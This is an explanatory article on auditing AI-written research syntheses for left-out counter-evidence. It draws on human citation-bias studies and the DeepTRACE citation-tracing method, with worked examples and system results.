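# Detecting counter-evidence left out of automatically generated research syntheses

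## What it means for a synthesis to leave out counter-evidence

A research synthesis summarizes what a body of studies shows about a question, such as whether a drug works or smaller classes raise test scores. In medicine, the most trusted form is the systematic review, in which a team collects and evaluates all the relevant studies under strict rules and documents every step. According to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*, two or three researchers typically screen tens of thousands of papers for one review, and a medical review usually takes 10 to 14 months. Because the team records how it searched for and selected studies, its members cannot easily pick those that suit a preferred conclusion, and outsiders can more easily spot bias.

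AI systems now write research syntheses too, often within minutes. These syntheses tend to look like competent reviews, with a source behind most sentences. Even when each of those sentences is true to its source, a synthesis can mislead by leaving out counter-evidence, which is relevant evidence that contradicts one of its claims or should lower confidence in it. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI systems for research work, lists incomplete coverage among the main weaknesses of automated literature review and notes that a gap at this stage carries over unnoticed into the ideas and papers that researchers build on the review.

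### From question to cited report

The simplest systems use retrieval-augmented generation. In the retrieval step, the system turns the user's question into a search query, matches it against an index of documents and gets back a ranked list. A language model then writes an answer with the top-ranked passages in its input.

A deep research agent plans its own searches, reads documents over many steps and writes a long report with citations. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into query planning (splitting the question into smaller ones), information acquisition (searching and filtering), memory management (storing and pruning intermediate findings) and answer generation. The agent cycles through these steps, so what it has already read can shape what it searches for next. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang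 and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler agent in its experiments, with only three actions. It can search (which returns titles, addresses and short snippets), fetch the text of one page, or stop.

*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a run of about 35 model calls by Munin, an open-source research assistant from Leipzig University. The system retrieves roughly 100 candidate papers, screens their abstracts in a single batch, reads 25 to 30 papers in full, takes notes, and drafts an outline and then the sections. It reads at most the abstracts of the remaining 70 or more papers.

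Systems also differ in when they look for sources. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Among the approaches that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve documents before writing and 18% write first and look for sources afterwards. Writing first seems more likely to leave out contrary evidence, because the search starts from a claim already on the page, and a document that contradicts the claim can change the synthesis only if the system revises what it wrote.

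### Ten trials and five citations

Suppose ten trials have tested a nasal spray against migraine. In six of them, patients on the spray had fewer attacks than patients on placebo. In the other four, they did not. All ten trials are published and of similar quality. A user asks a deep research agent whether the spray works. The agent answers that it does, cites five of the six favourable trials and describes each of them correctly.

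An auditor can score this report for citation accuracy, which is the share of cited statements that the cited source supports:

citation accuracy = supported cited statements / all cited statements = 5/5

The auditor can also compute recall, the share of the relevant items that the system found or reported. For the contrary trials it comes to:

recall of contrary trials = contrary trials reported / contrary trials in existence = 0/4

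The report includes 5 of the 6 favourable trials and none of the 4 contrary ones. A reader who relies on its citations therefore sees unanimous support, although the literature is split six to four. Recall over all ten trials is 5 of 10, which looks like ordinary incompleteness, and the imbalance shows only when recall is calculated separately for favourable and contrary trials.

Chance could also produce this list. Of the 252 ways to draw five trials from ten, 6 contain no contrary trial, so a random draw would give this result about 2.4% of the time. That is low enough to raise suspicion, but a single report on ten trials cannot establish a pattern. Auditors therefore look across many reports for selective omission, which means leaving out contrary evidence more readily than supporting evidence of similar relevance and quality. Omission can be selective without anyone intending it, for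 example if the four contrary trials are in journals that the agent cannot access.

### Four points of loss

A synthesis can leave out a contrary trial because the search does not find it, the agent does not open it, or the agent opens it but does not use it. Counter-evidence can also be lost when the report uses the trial but softens its findings or gives it little weight. The four missing trials can illustrate all of these cases.

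The search may never find the Oslo trial, because its paper uses the term "headache days" and the agent searched for "migraine attacks", or because the paper is behind a paywall. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at Texas A&M University's medical library, told The New Republic that AI tools give a false sense of having searched everything, though they can't access every database. Such gaps are not visible in the finished text either. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports weaknesses that appeared only in comparison with a review compiled by hand.

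Agents also miss trials because they write poor queries or stop searching too early. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to label the errors of two smaller models on fact-finding tasks. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, GPT-5 labelled queries as ineffective in 47 of 100 tasks for MiroThinker-30B and 41 for GPT-5-mini. On another test, XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75 of 100 tasks and MiroThinker-30B in only one, although both had the same tools. Because the tasks asked for specific facts and a model labelled the errors, these counts do not measure how often agents miss contrary studies. They do suggest that how long an agent keeps searching can depend largely on the model. Stopping early can also tilt a synthesis toward one side. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early supporting document can lead an agent to issue similar queries,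 open more supporting results and stop before it finds any counter-evidence.

The search did return the Lima trial, but the agent discarded it based on its abstract. Fischer and colleagues point out that the two possible screening mistakes have very different consequences. Keeping a useless paper wastes one reading and is visible in the log, whereas discarding a useful one is "silent and unrecoverable", and the user sees the same result as if the paper did not exist. They therefore set Munin's screening to keep borderline papers and to log each discarded paper with a reason. Relying on snippets carries a similar risk. If the Lima abstract emphasises a favourable secondary result, an agent that reads no further may even count the trial on the wrong side.

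The agent opened the Pune trial, but the trial's result never reached the text. This can happen when a system prunes intermediate findings. It can also happen when a system drafts in sections, because two papers with contradictory values may never be in the model's input together. Munin's designers try to prevent this with structured notes that have fixed fields for the claim, the value, the unit and the supporting quotation. The software then compares the values under each sub-question mechanically. How often agents lose contrary material at this stage is uncertain. Yu and colleagues also examined two report-writing systems on 100 tasks each. Their labels show neglected contradictions or one-sided sourcing in 10 reports from Open Deep Research and 23 from Step Deep Research. Because this category also includes relying too heavily on one source, it is at best a rough guide to omission.

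A second version of the report might cover the Turin trial by adding half a sentence, "although one smaller trial reported more modest results." Turin found no benefit at all, but the wording is vague enough that a checker comparing it with the source might let it pass. Citation accuracy would then become 6 of 6 and recall of contrary trials would rise to 1 of 4, yet the reader's impression would hardly change. The problem is the report's implicit weighting, the importance it gives each study through wording, order and space, without stating a rule. Fischer and colleagues count three steps at which a finding can lose content: from quotation to note, from note to section, and from section to finished document. Judging the strength of studies is a further difficulty. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model rated papers for relevance and then wrote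 a 1,500-word review from its own selection. The review seemed competent at first, but the model had trouble separating the stronger studies from the weaker ones.

### Why an omission is harder to check than a false statement

If the report had claimed that the Oslo trial found a benefit, an auditor could check that claim against the Oslo paper. But the report doesn't mention the trial, so nothing in it prompts the auditor to look for it, and even careful rechecking of all five citations won't reveal it. To find the omission, the auditor needs something outside the report to compare it with.

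Language models have particular trouble noticing what is missing from a text, which matters because auditors often rely on an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's output. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The best average score was 71.2% on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of answers that are correct. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, the three models tested this way scored at least 86.2%. Scores on omissions improved by 35.7% on average when a placeholder marked each missing line. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the exact scores are out of date, but the placeholder result still suggests that omissions are hard to detect because an unmarked gap leaves nothing in the text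 for the model to find.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same asymmetry in AI-written clinical notes. They paired each clean note with a flawed copy and measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy lower, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Detection improved, but only partly, when the system first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note.

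People may be less prone to overlooking omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions planted in clinical notes about as often as other planted errors. Perhaps the physicians already knew roughly what such a note should contain. The equivalent reader of a research synthesis would be an expert who knows the migraine trials, and few users who ask an AI system for a report have that knowledge. A clinical note can also be checked against a single transcript, whereas checking a synthesis requires somebody to assemble the literature first.

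### What an auditor may hold

How much an audit can detect depends on the material the auditor has. This material falls into five main kinds, and an auditor may have several.

- The report and the sources it cites. These allow citation tracing, which means following each statement to its source and checking whether the source supports it, as the audit method DeepTRACE does. An alert auditor can also notice that the report has softened the Turin result, provided that it cites Turin at all.
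- The retrieved set, meaning every document that the system's searches returned, whether or not the system opened or cited it. Lima, Pune and Turin are in this set. Oslo is not.
- The model's token probabilities, the likelihood that the model assigned to each word or fragment of a word as it wrote. An auditor who changes one source and runs the model again can see whether these probabilities shift, and so whether the source had any influence on the text. The test applies to documents that reached the model's input, and operators of commercial systems may not disclose the probabilities.
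- The search logs, or a fuller provenance record that also shows how the system derived its claims from documents. With these the auditor can tell that the agent rejected Lima at the abstract and opened Pune. They cannot show that the Oslo trial exists, though they can show that the agent never searched for "headache days".
- A reference corpus, a body of relevant studies that human reviewers, usually, have assembled independently of the system. Of the five, this gives the auditor the most direct way to discover Oslo.

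Building a reference corpus can take much of the work of a systematic review, and the corpus may still be incomplete. Arber, Wood and Miller, in *Search strategy development*, describe the aim of searching for a systematic review as identifying as many of the relevant studies as possible, and even a thorough search may miss some. It takes less work to judge the agent's selection against a candidate pool, a set of documents chosen before the audit, but the result then applies only to that pool, not to the whole literature. Xiao and colleagues use such a pool and take the average direction of its evidence as their target.

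### What should have been there

The example has so far assumed that the four contrary trials belonged in the report, which is often the point in dispute. A study can be irrelevant to the question, too poor to inform the answer, or a duplicate. Fischer and colleagues note that a preprint and its published version are one work with two identifiers, so an auditor who counts both would record two omissions where there was one. Leaving out such material is justified exclusion, and human reviewers do it all the time, but they keep a record. Cochrane, a leading organisation for systematic reviews in medicine, asks authors to list the excluded studies that a user might reasonably expect to find, with at least one explicit reason for each. A typical AI report gives no such list, so the reader cannot tell whether a study was considered and rejected or never found.

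Now suppose that the Pune trial enrolled children, the Oslo trial lost half its patients before the end, and the Lima and Turin trials were small. The score then depends on the rule the auditor applies.

| Rule for inclusion | Contrary trials that qualify | Recall of contrary trials |
|---|---|---|
| Every published trial | Oslo, Lima, Pune, Turin | 0 of 4 |
| Adults only | Oslo, Lima, Turin | 0 of 3 |
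| Adults only, few dropouts | Lima, Turin | 0 of 2 |
| Adults only, few dropouts, at least 200 patients | none | undefined |

Under the strictest rule, the report has omitted nothing, but that rule has to apply to favourable and unfavourable trials alike. If three of the five favourable trials in the report also had fewer than 200 patients, small size does not justify leaving out Lima and Turin. Applying a standard unevenly is a form of selective omission, and an auditor can detect it only by checking the included studies against the same standard as the missing ones.

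Publication bias is a different problem that arises before any AI system starts to search. Müller, Briel and colleagues (2013), in *Defining publication bias*, describe it as studies going unpublished because of the nature and direction of their results. They note that researchers have not agreed on a definition and often use the term for related distortions, such as reporting only some of a study's outcomes. If the sponsor of the nasal spray had run two more unsuccessful trials and not published them, there would be no papers for an agent to retrieve, and recall against the published literature would still have a denominator of four. Reviewers have separate tools for this problem, such as *ROB-ME* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2023), which assesses the risk of bias from evidence missing from a meta-analysis. An AI system that cites all ten published trials has omitted nothing it could have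 found, but its conclusion may still be too favourable.

A system can also err in the other direction by creating false balance, which means giving a weak minority view as much space as a well-supported majority view. If nineteen sound trials reach the same result and one badly run trial contradicts it, a report that spends one paragraph on the nineteen and an equally long paragraph on the one has perfect recall of contrary evidence, but it misleads the reader about how strongly the evidence favors one side. A developer who trained a system only to raise its recall of contrary studies might well get more reports like this. The inclusion rule therefore needs a second rule for how much weight each included study deserves.

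Any judgment that a synthesis left out counter-evidence depends on rules for which documents count and how to combine them, even if the auditor never writes those rules down. When the auditor sets them matters, because someone who has already read the report can pick the rule that gives the verdict they want. In the nasal spray example, a threshold of 200 patients would clear the report, while including every published trial would condemn it. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by fixing the documents and the way of combining them before the evaluation. They weight all documents equally by convention, but their method also accepts weights for study quality if the auditor sets them in advance.

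## How selective citation was measured in human reviews

Leng (2018), in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, points to an early demonstration of selective citation by Uffe Ravnskov, who in 1992 examined 22 cholesterol-lowering trials and found that other authors cited the supportive ones almost six times as often as the rest. Such counts show that some studies get more attention than others, but not which reviewers left out which studies, or whether those reviewers reached different conclusions from reviewers who included them.

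A claim-specific citation network can show selective citation. It records the papers that address one claim and the citations between them. Greenberg developed the method in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) to study a claim about a muscle disease, and Leng adapted it to study dietary advice for heart patients.

### Four diet trials and 62 reviews

Leng first specified the claim, which was that people with coronary heart disease benefit from eating less fat or from replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. The American Heart Association had recommended this kind of change in 1961, before any randomised trial had tested it in these patients.

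Leng then searched by keyword for relevant studies, which returned 244 publications. Nineteen trials looked relevant and four met his criteria, which required random assignment, patients with established heart disease, at least a year of follow-up, and published figures on heart attacks and deaths. He also checked the trials listed in recent systematic reviews and merged four papers on a trial in Oslo into one study.

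He gave reasons for each exclusion. He left out a Sydney trial from 1978 because its authors had published only overall death rates by 1984 and because no review cited it before 1985. The missing data are a good reason to exclude it, but the lack of citations is not, since a trial that every reviewer overlooked has been omitted completely.

Where the list of studies comes from also matters. Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017), in *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*, deliberately did not search reference lists for studies, because that would have given them too many articles that other authors already cited. Systematic reviewers often do search them. Vassar, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Citation bias in otolaryngology systematic reviews*, found that reviewers had searched reference lists in 390 of 539 systematic reviews in ear, nose and throat medicine,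 and had done no other supplementary search in 228 of those 390. An auditor who takes a reference corpus from such a review may therefore inherit some of the citation bias.

Leng then classified each trial by its authors' own conclusion. By this measure, the Oslo trial supported the diet and the other three did not. From each review, he collected the passages that discussed the trials. He labelled a review supportive if these passages implied that the trials favoured the diet, unsupportive if they implied the opposite, and neutral if they only described conflicting results. He published the passages, so other researchers can check his labels.

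Leng drew the citation links by recording which of the four trials each review cited. The network contains 62 English-language reviews published between 1969 and 1984. He found them through their citations of the trials, so the network excludes any review that cited none of the four.

Finally, he compared the groups. His main measure was density, the share of all possible citations that the reviewers actually made:

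density = citations made / (number of reviews × number of trials)

This equals the average recall of the reviews in a group. For all 62 reviews it was 121/248, or 0.49. In total, the reviewers cited the Oslo trial 57 times and the three contrary trials 64 times. Most of the imbalance is visible only when the reviews are separated by position, as in this table calculated from Leng's citation counts.

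| Position of the reviews | Number of reviews | Density | Citations of the Oslo trial | Citations of the three contrary trials | Reviews citing only Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 28 | 0.33 | 28 of 28 possible | 9 of 84 possible | 23 |
| Neutral | 17 | 0.68 | 17 of 17 | 29 of 51 | 1 |
| Unsupportive | 17 | 0.56 | 12 of 17 | 26 of 51 | 3 |

So 82% of the supportive reviews cited only the trial that agreed with them, and just one of the 28 cited all four trials. According to Leng, the supportive reviewers did not criticise the discrepant data. They ignored it or did not know that it existed. Recent meta-analyses of the four trials together show no significant difference in heart attacks, fatal heart disease or deaths from all causes. A reader of those 23 reviews would have seen clear support where the trials as a whole were inconclusive. (Leng makes no claim about whether such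 diets are good advice today.)

### Why the known preference for significant results was not enough

Authors tend to cite statistically significant results more often than others. *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* examined citations of eight major trials of tPA, a clot-dissolving drug for stroke. Authors cited the positive trials more than three times as often as the neutral ones and nearly ten times as often as the negative ones. Oslo was the only one of the four diet trials with statistically significant findings, so reviewers may have cited it for that reason alone.

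A general preference for significant results could explain why Oslo was the most cited trial overall, but not why the three groups of reviewers behaved so differently. If that preference were the only cause, neutral and unsupportive reviewers should have neglected the contrary trials about as much as supportive reviewers did. Yet the most cited contrary trial, a British study of soya-bean oil, appeared in 15 of the 17 neutral reviews, compared with 5 of the 28 supportive ones. Unsupportive reviewers cited the soya-bean trial and Oslo equally often, 12 times each.

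A chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if position made no difference, gave a p-value of 0.006. That value is probably somewhat too low, because the test treats all 121 citations as independent although many come from the same review. The gap between 9 of 84 and 29 of 51 is large enough that this seems unlikely to change the conclusion.

The cause of the gap is less clear. Reviewers may have formed their opinions from incomplete evidence. A reviewer who knew only the Oslo trial would naturally conclude that the trials supported the diet, and Leng would then label the review supportive. Alternatively, reviewers may have already favoured the diet and chosen evidence to match. Leng leaves both possibilities open, but he points out that the second fits the unsupportive reviews poorly, because most of those reviewers cited the trial that contradicted them.

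He also considers whether reviewers copied the selection from each other. If reviewers find trials by following the bibliographies of earlier reviews, one incomplete bibliography can lead to many more. Greenberg had proposed the same explanation for his own case, which involved a much larger citation network.

### How an imbalance spread through 242 papers

Greenberg studied a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres abnormally contain beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, or closely related molecules. He mapped a network of 242 papers and 675 citations. Only ten papers provided the main experimental data on the claim. Four supported it and six weakened or refuted it, but the four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten.

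Greenberg also counted citation paths, chains of citations leading from one paper to another. By 2007 there were 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones. Most of the growth in paths came from papers without data on the claim, and 95% of all paths ran through four review articles by the same research group.

He named three main kinds of distortion:

- Citation bias is the systematic ignoring of papers whose content conflicts with a claim.
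- Amplification is the growth of support through citations of papers that contain no data on the claim, such as reviews.
- Invention covers several ways of creating apparent facts through citation. An author may cite a hypothesis as if it were an established result (citation transmutation), cite a paper that doesn't address the claim at all (dead end citation), or change the meaning of what a paper reported (citation diversion).

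In one case of diversion, researchers found no beta amyloid or related protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited these results as confirming the claim. A reader can catch an error like this by opening the cited paper, whereas Greenberg had to collect the critical papers separately to measure citation bias.

He also simulated the citation network without the bias, by having every statement that supported the claim also cite critical papers with comparable content that were available at the time. Five of the six critical papers then became "authorities" under an algorithm similar to those that search engines use to rank pages. Omission alone was therefore enough to keep them at the margins of the network. The simulation measures only the papers' positions in the network, not how many scientists would have changed their minds.

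Two of the six critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones. One of these two was never cited again by the laboratory's researchers, even though they made 104 citations about beta amyloid to other papers with primary data. They must have known their own results, so they may have left the paper out on purpose.

### Forgetting a contrary twin study

*The psychology of experimental psychologists* (Bishop, 2019) describes an experience that gives a reason to be careful with that conclusion. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, studies genetic influences on children's language problems. In her talks she used to cite three twin studies that all found a strong genetic component. If one identical twin had a language disorder, the other often did too, and this was much less common among non-identical twins.

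In 2005, Hayiou-Thomas, Oliver and Plomin published a twin study with very different results. When one twin was affected, the other seldom was, whether or not they were identical. Bishop knew the findings well and had collaborated with the researchers, but she failed to mention the study in her talks for a year or two. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review. She had formed a clear view on the question and had trouble remembering results that did not fit it. When she went back to the study, she found a plausible explanation for the difference.

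This is one scientist's recollection, so we can't infer from it how common such forgetting is. But it shows that someone can know about a study, have no wish to hide it, and still leave it out of a summary.

Bishop adds that she may have been selective in the same way when she wrote about citation bias. She was delighted to find Greenberg's paper because it matched her experience, and she says she would almost certainly not have cited it if it had found no difference. A broader count looks less one-sided. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* (Urlings, Duyx and colleagues, 2019) cites a systematic review of 52 studies of citation bias, in which 29 studies found evidence of bias, 12 had mixed results and 11 found none.

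### Other reasons for a missing citation

A missing citation might simply mean that the author did not know the study, wrote before it came out, could not read its language or judged it too weak. The citation studies controlled for these explanations to very different degrees. The table includes the job strain study from *Don't Let the Truth Get in the Way of a Good Story* (Kivimäki, Batty and colleagues, 2014).

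| Study | Date | Language | Quality | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leng | All four trials appeared before the first review | English reviews only | Similar randomised trials, no quality score | Not separated |
| Greenberg | About 12 years of citations after all the data had appeared | English papers only | Discussed technical weaknesses, no quality score | Ruled out only for authors' own papers |
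| Kivimäki and colleagues | Adjusted for time available | Not considered | Compared with an independent score | Not separated |
| Duyx and colleagues | Counted only citations possible by date | Recorded | Rated cross-sectional studies | Not separated |
| Urlings and colleagues | Counted only citations possible by date | Not tested | Used study design as a stand-in | Not separated |

An article may go uncited because it appeared too late, and this is the easiest explanation to rule out. Duyx and colleagues studied 36 articles on whether swimming in chlorinated pools contributes to childhood asthma. They counted a citation as possible only if the older article had appeared before the newer one was submitted. This left 570 possible citations, of which 191 had been made. Language can also matter a great deal. All 191 citations went to the 33 articles in English, and none to the three in other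 languages.

Study quality is harder to account for, because omitting a low-quality study can be justified. Kivimäki and colleagues examined seven cohort studies of whether job strain raises the risk of coronary heart disease. A study had 16.5 more citations in the Scopus database for every additional 10% of excess risk it reported (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 25.0), after adjustment for how long it had been available. Higher-quality studies were not cited more. The most-cited study, on which Kivimäki was first author, had the lowest quality score, 4 on a scale from 0 to 12, while the two least-cited studies each scored 8.

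These results illustrate citation bias but cannot establish much on their own. There were only seven studies, and the most-cited one appeared in by far the most prestigious journal. The researchers did not adjust for the journal when they estimated the effect of the reported risk. They also counted every citation of a study, including any that criticised it.

Urlings and colleagues studied a much larger set of 169 publications on human health and bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics. After adjusting for study design, they found that the odds of an author citing a study were about 1.5 times as high if its results were statistically significant. They also tested whether authors preferred studies whose outcome matched their own, and found no sign of it (odds ratio 1.06, where 1 means no difference, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.42). The imbalance in this literature therefore looks like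 a general preference for positive results. Leng could reject that preference as a full explanation for the diet reviews.

In the swimming pool studies, articles that confirmed the link with asthma had 1.8 times the odds of being cited, but this result was not robust, and Duyx and colleagues call the evidence for citation bias not very strong. Shared authorship had a bigger effect in both networks: an article had roughly five times the odds of being cited if it shared an author with the citing article. Familiarity may therefore explain much of what looks like selection by outcome, particularly if one side of a debate publishes more than the other.

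None of the five studies could, in general, distinguish trials that reviewers did not know about from trials they chose to leave out. A citation network records that a reviewer did not cite a trial, but not what the reviewer had read or why they omitted it. This limits what we can conclude about the reviewer and about how to prevent similar omissions.

### From past authors to AI systems

Most of the method can also be used on AI reports, including classifying the reports themselves. If reports that favour a treatment leave out far more contrary trials than neutral reports do, a general lack of space is unlikely to be the reason.

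The effect sizes do not carry over to AI systems, because the odds ratios describe human authors, who have colleagues, careers and earlier papers of their own to cite. An AI system has no obvious equivalent of self-citation, but it could reproduce human authors' selective citation. If it ranked the four diet trials by how often the reviews cited them, Oslo would come first with 57 citations, and one of the contrary trials would come last with 15. A system that finds studies by following reference lists would have a similar problem.

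The biggest advantage of auditing an AI system is being able to run it again on the same question. Leng could not ask a reviewer from 1975 to write the review a second time with the soya-bean trial in front of them. An auditor can repeat a question to see how often the system omits a contrary trial, or reword it to see whether a leading question makes omissions more common. The auditor can also give the system the missing trial. If the system then reports it properly, the original failure was probably in the search. If it still leaves the trial out, the problem is in how the system selects or writes. The citation studies could not make the similar distinction between reviewers who did not know about a trial and those who chose to leave it out.

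Search logs can help with the same distinction, and with enough logs an auditor can test statistically whether a system drops contrary studies more readily than supporting ones. Tests of how completely AI tools search measure only whether the system finds the studies, which is the first part of the problem.

Twenty runs of one system use the same model and usually the same search index, so they are not equivalent to twenty independent reviewers. Leng's 62 reviews shared this weakness to some extent, since reviewers may have copied from each other. If all twenty reports on the nasal spray omit the four contrary trials, bad luck in a single run no longer plausibly explains the omission, but a single paywall still could. The auditor would have to change the index or provide the papers directly to test this. A commercial provider may also update the model or the index between runs, in which case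 the auditor is no longer testing the system that wrote the original report.

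## Tracing each statement to its sources with DeepTRACE

DeepTRACE automates citation tracing for deep research agents and for generative search engines, which answer a query with a short cited text. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues described the method in a September 2025 preprint, *DeepTRACE*. Venkit, Laban and colleagues presented a revised version under the same title at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Where the two versions differ, the figures below come from the revised one.

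The method is based on a user study in which participants identified 16 common failures of AI search tools. The researchers used these failures to define eight metrics covering an answer's text, sources and citations. None of the metrics measures whether the answer is correct.

### Building the two matrices

DeepTRACE processes each answer in five steps:

1. Browser scripts collect the question, the answer, its citations and the web addresses of the listed sources from the system's public website.
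2. A language model splits the answer into sentences, which serve as the statements, and marks each one as relevant to the question or as filler.
3. If the question is a debate question, the model labels each statement as pro, con or neutral towards the opinion implied in the question. It also rates how confident the answer sounds, from 1 to 5.
4. A scraper downloads the full text of every listed source.
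5. The software builds two tables with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the citation matrix, a cell contains 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if it does not. In the factual-support matrix, a cell contains 1 if the source supports the statement, according to an LLM judge that has read both.

The judge checks every statement against every listed source, including those the statement does not cite. DeepTRACE can therefore detect when an answer cites the wrong source for a claim that another listed source supports.

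The judge chooses from three verdicts: full support, partial support and no support. Venkit and colleagues do not explain how they convert partial support into a 0 or a 1. The lack of a verdict for contradiction is a more serious problem for finding counter-evidence, because a trial that refutes a statement gets the same 0 as an unrelated page. ConflictScore, a later method, adds a separate label for contradiction.

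Five of the metrics bear most directly on one-sided or badly sourced reports:

one-sided answer = 1 if the answer lacks pro statements or lacks con statements, otherwise 0

overconfident answer = 1 if the answer is one-sided and its confidence rating is 5, otherwise 0

unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports / all relevant statements

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

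citation thoroughness = citations whose source supports the statement / all statement–source pairs with support

The last two formulas have the same numerator, which is the number of cells that contain a 1 in both matrices.

### Three statements and four sources

Suppose a user asks, "Why should doctors prescribe the nasal spray for migraine?" The answer contains three statements and lists papers on four trials. The Quito, Osaka and Cairo trials found a benefit, but the Pune trial did not. The table below combines the two matrices. "Cited" means a 1 in the citation matrix, and "supports" means a 1 in the factual-support matrix.

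| Statement | Quito | Osaka | Cairo | Pune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spray reduces the number of attacks | cited, supports | cited, supports | supports | – |
| The benefit lasts for six months | supports | cited | supports | – |
| Most patients prefer the spray to tablets | – | – | cited | – |

Two of the answer's four citations are accurate, so citation accuracy is 2/4. In five statement-source pairs, the source supports the statement, and the answer cites two of these, so citation thoroughness is 2/5. No source supports the statement about tablets, so the share of unsupported statements is 1/3. All three statements favour prescribing the spray, so the answer is one-sided. If its wording is rated 5 for confidence, it is also overconfident.

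The Pune column is empty. DeepTRACE's "uncited sources" metric measures this as the share of listed sources that the answer never cites. (The formula in both versions of the paper has the cited sources in the numerator, but the worked example shows that it should be the uncited ones.) Here the share is 1/4, and an auditor who opens the unused paper will find the contrary result.

Suppose the system had removed Pune from its list. The share of uncited sources would fall from 1/4 to 0/3, while citation accuracy, citation thoroughness and the share of unsupported statements would stay the same. Omitting Pune more completely would therefore improve the answer's score.

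Adding the sentence "Some patients reported a sore nose" would make the answer count as balanced, because it is a point against the spray. Adding that the Pune trial found no benefit would have the same effect on the one-sidedness score, although readers would learn far more from it.

### How reliable the labels are

Two annotators judged 100 statement–source pairs by hand, and their labels correlated with the judge's at 0.62. If the annotators and the judge had each answered yes for half of the pairs, they would have agreed on 81. The study needed about 80,000 such judgments, so at that rate people would disagree with the judge on roughly 15,000 of them. Venkit and colleagues call their reliance on a language model for these judgments a limitation, and say that manual checks on this scale would have cost too much.

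The correlation for the confidence ratings was 0.72 on 100 answers. The researchers report no human check of the pro and con labels, although the one-sidedness metric depends entirely on them. A single wrong label can determine the score if an answer has only one statement on one side.

The scraper could not read about 15% of the addresses because the pages were behind a paywall or no longer available. The researchers excluded these sources from the calculations that need the full text. They point out that users probably could not have opened them either, but university researchers can often read paywalled articles. A statement supported only by such an article may therefore count as unsupported.

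### Results for search engines and deep research agents

The test set has 303 questions: 168 debate questions based on ProCon, a website that presents arguments on both sides of contentious issues, and 135 research questions contributed by experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. Venkit and colleagues count nine systems, but the ICLR version reports results for eleven configurations, all as of 27 August 2025. The table shows percentages.

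| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Uncited sources | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Search** | | | | | | |
| You.com | 51.6 | 19.4 | 1.1 | 30.8 | 68.3 | 24.4 |
| Bing | 48.7 | 29.5 | 36.2 | 23.1 | 65.8 | 20.5 |
| Perplexity | 83.4 | 81.6 | 8.4 | 31.6 | 49.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 90.4 | 70.7 | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.8 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 16.4 | 51.7 | 58.9 | 31.4 | 17.9 |
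| **Deep research** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| YouChat | 63.1 | 19.6 | 66.3 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.5 |
| YouChat (ARI) | 0.0 | not given | 0.0 | 62.9 | 39.3 | 96.8 |
| Perplexity | 63.1 | 5.6 | 57.5 | 97.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 |
| Copilot | 94.8 | 0.0 | 32.6 | 90.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 |
| Gemini | 80.1 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 27.1 |

Deep research did not reliably make answers more balanced. Perplexity's rate of one-sided answers fell from 83.4% in search mode to 63.1% in deep research mode, but Microsoft's rose from 48.7% for Bing to 94.8% for Copilot. The deep research answers sounded less certain, and none of these agents gave overconfident answers to more than a fifth of the debate questions.

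The ICLR version repeats two summaries from the preprint that no longer fit its own table. It reports that between 54.7% and 94.8% of deep research answers to debate questions are one-sided, but YouChat's ARI mode, which is missing from the preprint, gave no one-sided answers. It also reports that citation accuracy ranges from 40% to 80%, although the lowest value in the table is 31.4%. Gemini's citation accuracy is 40.3% in the text and 50.3% in the table.

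Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. Perplexity's deep research answers contain on average about 30 statements, of which about seven are relevant, and about six citations. If 58% of the citations are accurate, three or four per answer point to a source that supports the statement. But if 97.5% of the relevant statements are unsupported, the average answer has less than one relevant statement with any support. The accurate citations might belong mostly to statements marked as filler, but according to the model's instructions, sentences with citations are almost always relevant. Averaging across answers could account for some of the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, the 97.5% is weak evidence about how often Perplexity's claims lack support.

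A system can score well on balance even when its sources don't support most of its relevant statements. Every debate answer from ARI included at least one statement on each side, but almost two thirds of the relevant statements had no support in any of the listed sources, even though an average answer listed about 199.

### What the one-sidedness score measures

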